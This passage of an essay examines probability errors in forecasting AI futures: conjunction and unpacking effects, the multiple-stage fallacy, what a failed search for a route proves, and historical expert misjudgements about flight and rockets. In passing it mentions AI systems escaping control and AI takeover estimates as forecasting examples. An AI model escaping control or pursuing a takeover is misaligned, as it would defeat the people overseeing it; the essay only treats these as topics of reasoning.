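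Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for both together. *Naive Probability* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2014), which studied estimates for real future events, proposed instead that intuition roughly averages the parts. Averaging would be a serious error with a long scenario, because ten likely steps would average out to "likely" even if all ten together were unlikely. But averaging cannot be the whole explanation. An average is never higher than its highest part, yet in a problem about a runner, 48 percent of students ranked the combination of a fast second half and a mile under four minutes above each of those events separately.

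### Unpacking

Details can also list different ways an event might happen. This is called *unpacking*, and it tends to raise the event's judged probability. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes a study in which one group judged the chance that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group gave the higher median estimate, though the two descriptions cover the same outcomes.

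Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (not the Jonathan Koehler of the DNA studies) explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

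According to the theory, a general description also has no more support, and usually less, than its parts have in total when people consider them separately. For example, "homicide" gets less support than "homicide by an acquaintance" and "homicide by a stranger" get together. Unpacking A into its parts therefore raises A's judged probability, and unpacking B lowers A's.

Suppose exactly one of four outcomes must happen, and each has a support of 1. Someone who counts the alternatives' full support will assign each outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. But if lumping the three alternatives together as "not this one" halves their support, each outcome gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 percent, and the four probabilities add up to 160 percent.

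Totals above 100 percent are normal, and researchers have also found them in physicians and options traders. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and named a course the student had taken. They asked for the probability of each major in separate questions. Only 7 of the 115 gave totals of 100 percent or less. The totals were higher when the course was typical of social scientists, like statistics, than when it was untypical, like modern physics. A typical course fits all four majors better, but it cannot make all four more likely, because their probabilities must still add up to 100 percent.

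AI news may work the same way. A report of record spending on data centres can make a takeoff seem more likely, because it means more computing power, and also make a plateau seem more likely, because it suggests a bubble that will burst. Someone who raises their probabilities for two of the three outcomes (takeoff, plateau and steady progress) without lowering the third has made a mistake.

Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100 percent, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below that. So the unpacking effect is only a tendency, and nobody can correct an estimate by subtracting a fixed amount for it.

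### What people miss when a list is incomplete

The unpacked estimate is sometimes the better one, as Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs covered reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as the ignition, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last one for "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches.

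Some people saw a tree with three of the main branches missing, and they should have moved all the cases from those branches into "all other problems". Experienced mechanics raised their estimate for that category by only about half as much as they should have, and non-mechanics did much worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

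This matters for any list in an argument about AI. Someone who reads four ways for AI progress to stall, or four ways for an AI system to escape control, will probably give too little weight to a fifth that the list omits. A list of four obstacles that engineers have since overcome can likewise give the impression that none remain.

*Fault Trees* also limits how far one can generalise about detail, because describing the whole tree or some of its branches more fully had only small effects. But presenting one branch as two made people think it more important. An author can therefore make a possibility look bigger by dividing it up, even when the reader has to keep to a total of 100.

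### Experts who imagined too much

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how imagining many futures affects experts' forecasts. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how he had specialists work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent. Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for things that did not happen.

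Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were better forecasters overall, but the exercise harmed their forecasts more, most of all in their own speciality. Hedgehogs escaped the error by dismissing the strange scenarios. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that more detail made the inflation worse, and that scenarios of change inflated estimates more than scenarios of continuity. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

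LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and it covers only two topics. Canada did not break up, and an exercise that raises the probability people give to change will look inaccurate when nothing changes. The impossible totals are stronger evidence, because they would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada. They suggest that the danger is greatest for open-minded specialists who spend their time imagining change, and many people who write AI scenarios fit that description. Hedgehogs still forecast worse in general, so this is not a reason to become one.

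A fuller list helped people with the car but harmed the experts on Canada. This is probably because the people using the fault tree had 100 cases to divide among its branches, so giving more to one branch meant taking from another, whereas Tetlock's experts could raise the probability of one scenario without lowering the others.

### Ten steps and three routes

A *scenario forecast* is a forecast written as a concrete, dated sequence of events. Take an invented one in which a laboratory builds a model that can do a research engineer's job, the model speeds up the laboratory's research, new chips arrive on time, no rival catches up, and so on for ten steps. Suppose each step is 80 percent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of

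0.8 × 0.8 × ... × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. A reader could nod at every step, be right each time that it was likely, and still finish with a story that will probably not come true. The same goes for a ten-step story in which training data run short, investors lose patience and progress stops.

The story's probability depends heavily on the probability of each step. At 90 percent per step, the story has a probability of about 35 percent, and at 95 percent, about 60 percent. Few people could tell from evidence whether a step's probability is 80 or 95 percent, yet that difference determines whether the whole story is unlikely or more likely than not.

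An outcome can also come about by several routes. If an AI system could acquire some ability in three independent ways, each with a 30 percent chance of working, all three fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

or about 66 percent, even though each route will probably fail. A sceptic who dismisses such routes one at a time will miss this.

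This calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose all three need a continued supply of advanced chips, which has a 50 percent chance, and each then has a 60 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47 percent. If the routes always succeed or fail together, it is only 30 percent. Small overestimates also add up over a long list of routes. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 65 percent, but if the right figure is 2 percent each, it is 18 percent.

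### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is a good corrective to its persuasiveness, but it can also make almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this error the *multiple-stage fallacy* in a post reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of winning the nomination, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25 percent.

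Yudkowsky argues that three mistakes make people underestimate a scenario's probability when they multiply the probabilities of its stages. They use the probability of each stage as it looks today, when they should ask how likely it is given that all the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the stages they treat as required are not. They also avoid extreme probabilities such as 95 percent, so listing enough stages can push the product towards zero.

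An invented AI example shows how much damage the first mistake can do. Suppose an AI system must pass six tests of ability, and there is a 20 percent chance that today's methods work well on nearly everything. If they do, the system passes each test with a probability of 95 percent, and if they don't, 40 percent. Seen from today, each test has a 51 percent chance, and multiplying six of those gives under 2 percent. The correct answer is

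0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.15

or 15 percent, more than eight times as much. A system that has passed four tests has very probably benefited from good methods, and its chance of passing the fifth is about 89 percent. Hardly anyone would dare to write down 89 percent for the fifth test while the first still looked like a coin toss.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used many stages to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also said he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter recalled that superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, used the method all the time.

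Kaufman's request is reasonable, because Yudkowsky chose a case in which the improbable thing happened, and even perfectly calibrated forecasters will see some of their 2 percent events occur. The markets' 74 percent is better evidence than Trump's success alone, because it suggests that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were too low given the earlier ones, but it is still only one case. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further, arguing that even multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers, for instance for an AI takeover, though its author is only 75 percent confident that the post's claims are largely correct. The multiplication itself is sound, but Yudkowsky describes ways of choosing bad numbers to multiply, which someone who has just learned about the conjunction rule can easily miss. The reference entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns that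 such readers may find a long chain of stages more persuasive than others do.

### The story and its outcome

Both kinds of error come from confusing the probability of a story with the probability of the outcome it illustrates. The two are related by

P(outcome) = P(outcome by this story) + P(outcome in any other way)

Showing that one step of *AI 2027* is unlikely lowers the probability that the outcome happens in the way the scenario describes, but the probability that it happens some other way may be large or small. Defenders of the scenario, likewise, cannot infer that the outcome is probable because the details are credible. One can test which steps matter by removing each in turn and asking whether the outcome could still happen. If an AI system could still automate research with a different company in the lead, the probability that this particular company leads should not be multiplied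 into the estimate for the outcome. If the outcome requires a step, such as having enough computing power to run the system, uncertainty about that step lowers the probability of the outcome itself.

Detail can make a forecast more useful while making it less likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an inflation forecast of 6 to 9 percent, which may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent. A dated scenario gives people something definite to check later. It is less likely to be right in every particular, but the first wrong date does not refute the outcome it predicts.

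### Making the probabilities add up

A forecaster can catch many of these errors by writing down outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility, including "something else", and adding up the probabilities. Suppose someone has judged four outcomes for the next five years separately:

| Outcome | First estimate | Divided by 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 35% | 24% |
| Steady progress | 60% | 41% |
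| Plateau | 40% | 28% |
| Something else | 10% | 7% |
| Total | 145% | 100% |

Such totals expose this person to what philosophers call a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The person should be willing to pay $35 for a ticket worth $100 if there is a takeoff, $60 for one worth $100 if progress is steady, and so on. All four tickets cost $145 together, and exactly one will pay $100, so the person loses $45 whatever happens.

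Dividing by the total removes the contradiction, but it assumes that every estimate is too high by the same proportion. If imagining change inflates estimates more than imagining continuity does, as in Tetlock's exercises, the corrected figures for takeoff and plateau will still be too high relative to the one for steady progress. Reconsidering each estimate is better, with division as a fallback. There is some evidence that mechanical correction helps. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* reports that adjusting intelligence analysts' probabilities to make them consistent and then combining different analysts' estimates together cut the average error by 61 percent.

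The probabilities someone gives to two events and their combination can obey the conjunction rule and still be inconsistent. Khemlani and colleagues give the example of someone who puts snow at 70 percent, freezing at 70 percent, and both at 30 percent. This obeys the rule but leaves a probability of minus 10 percent for neither. Two events at 70 percent each must happen together at least 40 percent of the time, because P(A and B) cannot be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. A sceptic who accepts that two advances are each likely must therefore also accept a minimum probability for the combination.

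Counting cases makes both checks easier. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for the second. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 percent did so, and only 11 percent did when they were first asked how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster can use the same method by imagining 100 versions of the next five years and dividing them among the possible outcomes. *Fault Trees* found that splitting a branch makes it look more important, so the exercise is worth doing twice, once with "takeoff" as a single outcome and once with fast and slow takeoffs listed separately. If the total for takeoff is higher the second time, the way the outcomes were listed has affected the forecast.

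## What it shows when nobody can picture how something would be done

Someone who says "I cannot see how a machine could do that" has looked for a way and found none. How much this should lower the probability that a machine could do it depends on how likely the person was to find a way if there is one. A man who glances around the kitchen and doesn't see his keys has learned little about whether they are in the house, but he learns a good deal if he empties every drawer in every room. Hattiangadi's argument about self-improving machines rests on a failed search of this kind.

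### The arithmetic of a failed search

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a workable route to some capability exists. Let *s* be the probability that the searchers would find a route if there is one. They can come back with nothing because a route exists and they missed it, which has probability p(1 − s), or because there is no route, which has probability 1 − p. After they fail, the probability that a route exists is

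P(route exists | search failed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance (p) that a way to do something exists, and people who search for one report that they could not see how to do it. If the search was weak, with a 20 percent chance (s) of finding a way that exists, the probability that there is one falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26 percent. If the search was thorough, with s at 90 percent, it falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4 percent.

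If s is the chance that a search would find a route to a capability when one exists, the likelihood ratio of a failed search is 1 − s, because a search for a route that does not exist always fails. "I cannot see how" is therefore at least slight evidence against a capability, unless the search had no chance of success, and it rules the capability out only if the search was certain to find a route that existed.

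When several people fail to find a route, the number of people matters less than how differently they searched. If ten people search independently and each has a 20 percent chance of finding an existing route, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Their joint failure lowers the probability that a route exists from 30 percent to about 4 percent, as much as one thorough search does. But if all ten have read the same textbooks and tried the same ideas, the last nine failures add no evidence, and the probability stays at the 26 percent it reached after the first.

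Enthusiasts rely on failed searches too. "I see no reason why it couldn't work" means that the speaker looked for an obstacle and found none. If there is a 70 percent chance that a fatal obstacle exists, and a casual look would reveal an existing one only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the 70 percent only to about 65. A founder who spends an afternoon looking for obstacles has no better evidence than a critic who spends the same time looking for a way to do it.

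The formula concerns whether a route exists, but a forecaster also needs the chance that somebody will find and follow it by a given year. The formula also covers only the means available when people searched. If engineers later get a lighter engine or a faster chip, the old failures are weak evidence of what they can do with it.

### What makes a search thorough

Expertise and effort raise *s*, because someone who knows the field will recognise a route that a layman would miss. They help most when the searchers also know what all the options are. For more than two thousand years, mathematicians tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. The rules fix exactly which constructions are allowed, so in the nineteenth century mathematicians could prove that none of them works. A proof of this kind amounts to a search with *s* equal to 100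 percent. The French Academy of Sciences had already stopped examining attempts to square the circle in 1775, based on little more than the long record of failure, and the proof later confirmed that no attempt could have succeeded.

At that time the Academy also refused to examine perpetual motion machines, and physicists later found a law, the conservation of energy, that rules them out without a check of each design. Known physical limits can therefore make a search very thorough. But a calculation from physical law covers only the arrangement assumed in it. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need a million tons of take-off weight for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. The right figure was very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket used most of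 its fuel fighting gravity.

The size of the error is less surprising than it looks. For a simple rocket,

take-off weight / final weight = e^(v/u)

where *v* is the total change of speed the trip requires, *u* is the speed of the exhaust and *e* is about 2.718. Because v is in the exponent, an estimate of v less than three times too high is enough to turn one ton per pound into a million.

Searches for routes to an AI capability rarely resemble the search for a way to square the circle. Nobody has a list of all possible ways to train or build a machine, and for most of the disputed abilities, nobody has named a physical law that would prevent them. An expert's failure to see how something could be done is still stronger evidence than a layman's, but s is probably well below 90 percent.

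### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke began *Profiles of the Future* (1962) with two chapters on experts who had wrongly called things impossible. The blog Fabius Maximus reprinted shortened versions as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) and *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). Campbell is one of Clarke's examples of a "failure of nerve", in which an expert doesn't see where the facts lead even though all the relevant ones were available. Others had published the correct results for rockets years before Campbell wrote.

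Clarke uses "failure of imagination" for cases where an expert handles the known facts correctly, but the vital facts are still undiscovered and the expert does not admit that they might exist. His sense is narrower than the usual one, which covers any case where someone misses or dismisses a possibility because they did not picture it or how it could come about. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical make-up of the stars. Astronomers have since learned it by using the spectroscope to spread starlight into its colours.

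Clarke is too generous when he excuses Comte because no one could have imagined the spectroscope. About twenty years before Comte wrote, Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, though nobody yet knew that they revealed which elements were present. Part of what the method required was already known, so the case falls somewhere between Clarke's two kinds.

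The formula can account for means that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose that a route, if one exists, has a 60 percent chance of using known means, and that the experts would find 95 percent of such routes. Then s is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 percent, and their failure to find a route lowers a 30 percent probability that one exists to about 16 percent. Experts who ignore undiscovered means would set s at 95 percent and get about 2 percent. The 60 percent is hard to estimate, and Clarke thought breakthroughs could never be anticipated, but one can at least ask how often past successes in the same field used means that nobody had known about ten or twenty years earlier.

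### Newcomb and the flying machine

Clarke's best-known case is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. The passage Clarke quotes is genuine and comes from an essay in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. In it, Newcomb denies that "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" can make a practical machine for flying long distances. He thought this was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

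One of Newcomb's arguments was that large machines fly worse than small ones, because doubling a machine's dimensions gives it eight times the weight but only four times the wing surface. In an earlier *McClure's Magazine* article, *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

Newcomb also asked how the pilot would stop. Speed alone holds the machine up, he argued, so it falls when it slows down. He did not think even "the most imaginative inventor" had solved this on paper, and he thought the problem was insurmountable partly because every attempt had failed.

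These arguments amount to a search, and we can see where it was incomplete. When Newcomb asked whether flight was possible with known means, he considered a machine driven by "electricity or steam", but the Wright brothers used a petrol engine, which already powered cars. For the landing problem, he pictured a wing ten feet square moving at a few hundred feet per second. The Wrights' machine had about five times that area and flew at roughly 45 feet per second, slow enough to land on skids in the sand. The scaling law was correct, but Newcomb conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that it applies only to enlarging the same design. Clarke's label fits to the extent that the means were available, but Newcomb's failure in the essay was more that he considered too few options than that he lacked courage.

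Newcomb was also more open-minded than the famous sentence suggests. His preface says that most of the essay came from *The Independent*, a New York weekly. Today in Science History dates that article to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. It quotes the article as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" discover natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird. The book weakens this to "not impossible". So Newcomb expected roughly the right outcome but was wrong about how it would be achieved.

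Clarke adds that when Newcomb heard of the Wrights' success, he still denied that a flying machine could ever carry a passenger as well as a pilot. Clarke gives no source for this. Newcomb had made much the same claim in 1901, before the Wrights' success, when he wrote that even with some new metal or force a machine could carry no more than its owner. Perhaps he repeated it later, or perhaps Clarke's story gives the 1901 remark a later, more embarrassing date.

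Newcomb also made a more general argument about imagination. He said that someone asked in 1800 to picture the wonders of the coming century would have included the flying machine but not the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. He inferred that progress comes from unexpected directions, and that "we have seen many wonders" is a poor reason to expect one that people have long sought and never found. This argument has some force, because people had tried to fly many times over the centuries. But none of them had a light engine, so their failures showed little about what someone with one could do.

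### Woolley and the Moon

Another of Clarke's cases is Richard Woolley, who arrived in England to become Astronomer Royal and told the press that space travel was "utter bilge". A year later, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In a *Spectator* column from the time, Pharos (1956) quoted Woolley as saying at London Airport that "all this talk of interplanetary travel" was utter bilge and "rather rot".

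Mike Dworetsky of University College London gave a fuller version in a 2004 letter to Times Higher Education, correcting an article that had attributed "bunk" to the wrong astronomer and the wrong year. According to Dworetsky, a journalist had asked about flying saucers and trips to the Moon, and Woolley answered that the *writing* about space travel was bilge and that going to the Moon "would cost as much as a major war". Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites, but Dworetsky argues that he didn't foresee a great power spending so much for prestige.

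A letter written 48 years later is weaker evidence than a report from the same week, and Pharos does not mention cost. But in both accounts Woolley dismisses journeys to other worlds, or the talk about them, and a satellite in orbit did not refute that. If he did make the remark about cost, it was a fair estimate, since the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, not much less than the United States spent fighting the Korean War.

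Clarke has better evidence against Woolley in a March 1936 book review in *Nature*, signed with Woolley's initials. The reviewer made the mistaken engineering claim that rocket flight into space was "essentially impracticable" because of "fundamental" difficulties, and rejected the comparison with earlier doubts about aeroplanes.

A third case is harder to judge because of its dates. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American war research, told a Senate committee that an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was "impossible for many years", because he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to build one. The Soviet Union flew a rocket of that range in August 1957. Bush gave no number of years, and nearly twelve might well count as "many". His worse mistake was advising Americans to leave such rockets out of their thinking.

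### The dismissals nobody collects

Clarke's First Law holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong". A list of experts' blunders cannot support this, because it leaves out the times they were right. Suppose experts call 1,000 proposals impossible and are right about 950 of them. A book about the other 50 would contain only mistakes, even though the experts were right 95 percent of the time.

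Newcomb's own essays contain some of the missing cases. He called it futile to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell, because no known material would withstand the pressure. Nobody has yet flown such a balloon. He also sided with the scientists who had ridiculed a project funded by Congress to make rain in Texas by setting off dynamite in the sky, and few people would defend that project today.

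Clarke's opposite maxim is harder to test. He wrote that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice "if it is desired greatly enough". Whenever something possible fails to appear, a defender can answer that people did not want it enough.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

There may be good reason to expect a result even when nobody can see how it will come about. Yudkowsky often makes this point with chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict which moves will beat him, because that would take a grandmaster's skill, but he can be almost certain that he will lose.

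Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, which rates players from their past results, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91, and one rated 800 points above has an expected score of 0.99. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so we can forecast the result without knowing which moves will be played. A sceptic who demands to know exactly how a more capable machine would design a drug or win a market is therefore asking for more than a forecast needs.

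But the prediction is only as reliable as the evidence of the stranger's strength. If the beginner thinks the stranger is equally likely to be 400 points stronger or exactly his equal, the stranger's expected score falls from 0.91 to about 0.7. In arguments about AI, people often disagree about how strong the system will be. Someone who says "A superintelligent system would find a way" assumes that such a system will exist and that its ability will extend to the task. A chess rating is based on games of chess, and no system has a comparable rating for curing ageing. Calling a system superintelligent provides no evidence that it could do this, though measured success on similar tasks can provide some.

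Some tasks also have limits that skill cannot remove. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, however brilliant one of them is. A grandmaster left with a bare king cannot beat a beginner, and no intelligence can square the circle with only a straightedge and compass.

However, people can mistake a limit on one method for a limit on the task. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton argued against shooting a projectile at the Moon. He reasoned that a gram needs about 15,000 calories of energy to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine contains less than 1,500. Both figures are about right. But as Clarke points out, the fuel can burn close to the Earth instead of escaping, so ten or more grams of it can send up one gram of cargo. Engineers met the energy requirement this way.

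The chess prediction also depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. Ratings don't help predict who will win if the grandmaster is secretly trying to lose. Similarly, someone who predicts what a very capable AI system will bring about has to give reasons to think that it will pursue that result as well as that it could achieve it.

### What Vinge's claim permits

Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that our models of the future stop working once minds greater than human ones exist. Clarke had made a similar point in a talk about what life would be like in 2001, published in a Caltech magazine around 1970, saying that "all bets are off" when ultra-intelligent machines arrive. Newcomb had the underlying idea in 1901, when he wondered whether a being who understood molecules could explain them to us any better than we could explain a ship's engines to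 a fish.

As a claim about steps, this puts people in the position of the beginner at the chessboard, since nobody can write out in advance the reasoning of a mind much better than their own. But people can still forecast other things about such minds. Vinge himself forecast when they would arrive, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. People can also forecast that these minds will not break the conservation of energy, or that they will probably achieve a known aim that is within their power.

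The claim does rule out any confident, detailed story about the world afterwards, whether everyone prospers, everyone dies, or life goes on much as before. People who say that nobody can see past a certain point and then describe what lies there need a further argument, based on the machines' aims or on physical limits.

Clarke did not keep to his own restriction. He thought ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001 and that they made any discussion of the future "meaningless". He then spent the rest of the talk describing the homes, food and jobs of 2001. By his own estimate, most of those forecasts were about a world that would probably not exist.

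### Strangeness and improbability

A future can also seem unlikely because it is strange. Yudkowsky calls this the *absurdity heuristic*: the less something resembles what we know, the less probable we think it is. It works well in ordinary life, where unsupported objects nearly always fall. He thinks it goes wrong in three cases: when we know a law that should override appearances, as with a helium balloon, which rises; when we ignore abstract evidence because its conclusion sounds silly; and when appearances themselves change over the period in question. Scott Alexander discusses this heuristic in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, where he asks how to avoid being like the person who rejects evolution because it seems obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans.

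Yudkowsky goes further and argues that, over the past few centuries, calling future developments absurd has worked worse than saying "I don't know". This is a strong claim, and its truth depends on how often absurd-sounding predictions come true. Suppose one person gives every such prediction a 1 percent chance and another always says 50 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The second person's penalty is always 0.25. The first person's is almost zero when the event doesn't happen and 0.98 when it does, so the first person does worse overall only if more than about a quarter of the predictions come true. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, the threshold is about 15 percent.

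The strangeness of a prediction can justify giving it a low probability, but how low depends on how often similarly strange predictions have come true, which few people who call a prediction "absurd" have counted. If 10 percent of them came true, 1 percent would be a bad estimate. Aeroplanes and atomic power are not enough to show that the rate is that high, because they come from the same kind of list as Clarke's blunders, one that collects cases where the doubters were wrong.

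Young children take the heuristic much further. In *Improbable or Impossible?*, Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey (2007) asked children and adults whether certain events could happen in real life. Adults distinguished improbable events, such as finding an alligator under the bed, from impossible ones, but the youngest children tended to say that neither could happen. Shtulman and Carey suggested that when the children could not think of circumstances that would cause an event, they took this as evidence that there were none. In terms of the formula, the children treat s as 100 percent.

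The children seem to mean what they say. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) asked four- to seven-year-olds about such events in different ways, including whether they had ever happened. Each time, the children mostly said no to the improbable ones.

A rival explanation is that children search their memories for something similar instead of looking for a cause. In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, Goulding and Friedman told 120 children aged four to six either an ordinary fact or an improbable one, then asked them about a related improbable event. The children were more likely to accept the event when it resembled one they knew about. But preschoolers are also more likely to accept improbable events after their parents suggest how the events could happen. This fits Shtulman and Carey's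 account, so both explanations may be partly right.

Adults generally accept that an alligator could be under the bed, so these results do not apply directly to them. If adults reason in similar ways about unfamiliar technology, one of the two explanations predicts that describing a mechanism would change a sceptic's mind about an AI capability, and the other predicts that demonstrating a system that already does something similar would. A working system is usually better evidence, because a plausible mechanism may still fail in practice. But a sceptic who accepts only precedents will reject every really new capability, including those about to arrive.

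## Accusing opponents of too little or too much imagination

To judge how much a failed search proves, one has to find out what people looked for and how. It is quicker to criticize their imagination. People who expect very powerful AI systems accuse doubters of being unable to grasp how powerful these systems will be, and doubters accuse them of imagining magic.

### "You don't understand how powerful it will be"

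In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complains about being accused of too little imagination. When he questions whether we should fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of the mental work people do, he is often told that he does not understand how powerful it will be. Brooks answers that this is not an argument.

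Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make the accusation in *AI Risk Skepticism*, which sorts sceptics' arguments by the kind of mistaken thinking involved and hopes to reveal the critics' motivations. The researcher Andrew Ng thinks the future is too uncertain for worries about advanced AI to mean much, and they object that "a lack of imagination" is no excuse for ignoring long-term risks. But Ng was talking about uncertainty, and someone can imagine many futures in detail and still think that nobody knows which one to prepare for. Elsewhere they give a better answer, which addresses Ng's argument rather than a supposed failing in him, that something can be hard to predict without being impossible to prepare for.

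### Newton and the phone

Brooks's essay is also the best-known source of the second accusation. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton to the present and handing him an iPhone, which plays films and church music and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton knew a lot about light, but he could not explain the device, so he could not tell what it is unable to do. He might wonder whether it also turns lead into gold, or suppose that it works forever, as a prism does, because he has never heard of a battery.

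The example illustrates Arthur C. Clarke's third law, from a 1968 letter to *Science*: "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". Brooks explains in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that people have no mental model of a technology far beyond anything they know, and so cannot know its limits. He therefore complains that believers who imagine AGI as a machine without limits can answer any obstacle a doubter names by saying that a sufficiently advanced machine would get round it. Nothing could refute such a claim, and Brooks regards it as a matter of faith.

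That is fair criticism of claims that really have no limits. But the phone in the example exists, and an accurate description of it in 1690 would have sounded like magic. Clarke's law is about what observers understand, which tells us little about what engineers will build. Newton could also have underestimated the phone, since nothing about a glowing piece of glass suggests that it can carry a voice across the Atlantic.

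Other writers have told much the same story for different purposes. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines sending Newton a modern chemistry textbook. Newton would learn that we have found the philosopher's stone, that the gold it makes is radioactive, and that every star is another such stone, and it would all sound like mysticism to him. Cegłowski concludes that we understand the mind about as well as the alchemists understood matter, and should distrust our theories about superintelligence.

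Yudkowsky gives his version in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argues that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. He concludes that a much more capable mind could use methods we would not recognise as solutions.

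People have used the same kind of story to argue that claims about AGI are irrefutable, that our theories of it are unreliable, and that it could do far more than we expect. The story gives no reason to choose one of these conclusions over the others. Even the air conditioner needs power and has to put the heat somewhere, limits that nobody in 1517 could have worked out.

### Religion and business

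Cegłowski divides his objections into "inside" ones, which address the argument for superintelligence on its merits, and "outside" ones, which judge it by its form and the people who believe it. Suppose people in robes come to your door and make an ironclad case that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the outside view would count the robes against them. Cegłowski sees belief in superintelligence as a religion, with a godlike machine, great urgency, a need for money and, by his count, four separate routes to immortality. He also asks, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the comparison to religion approvingly.

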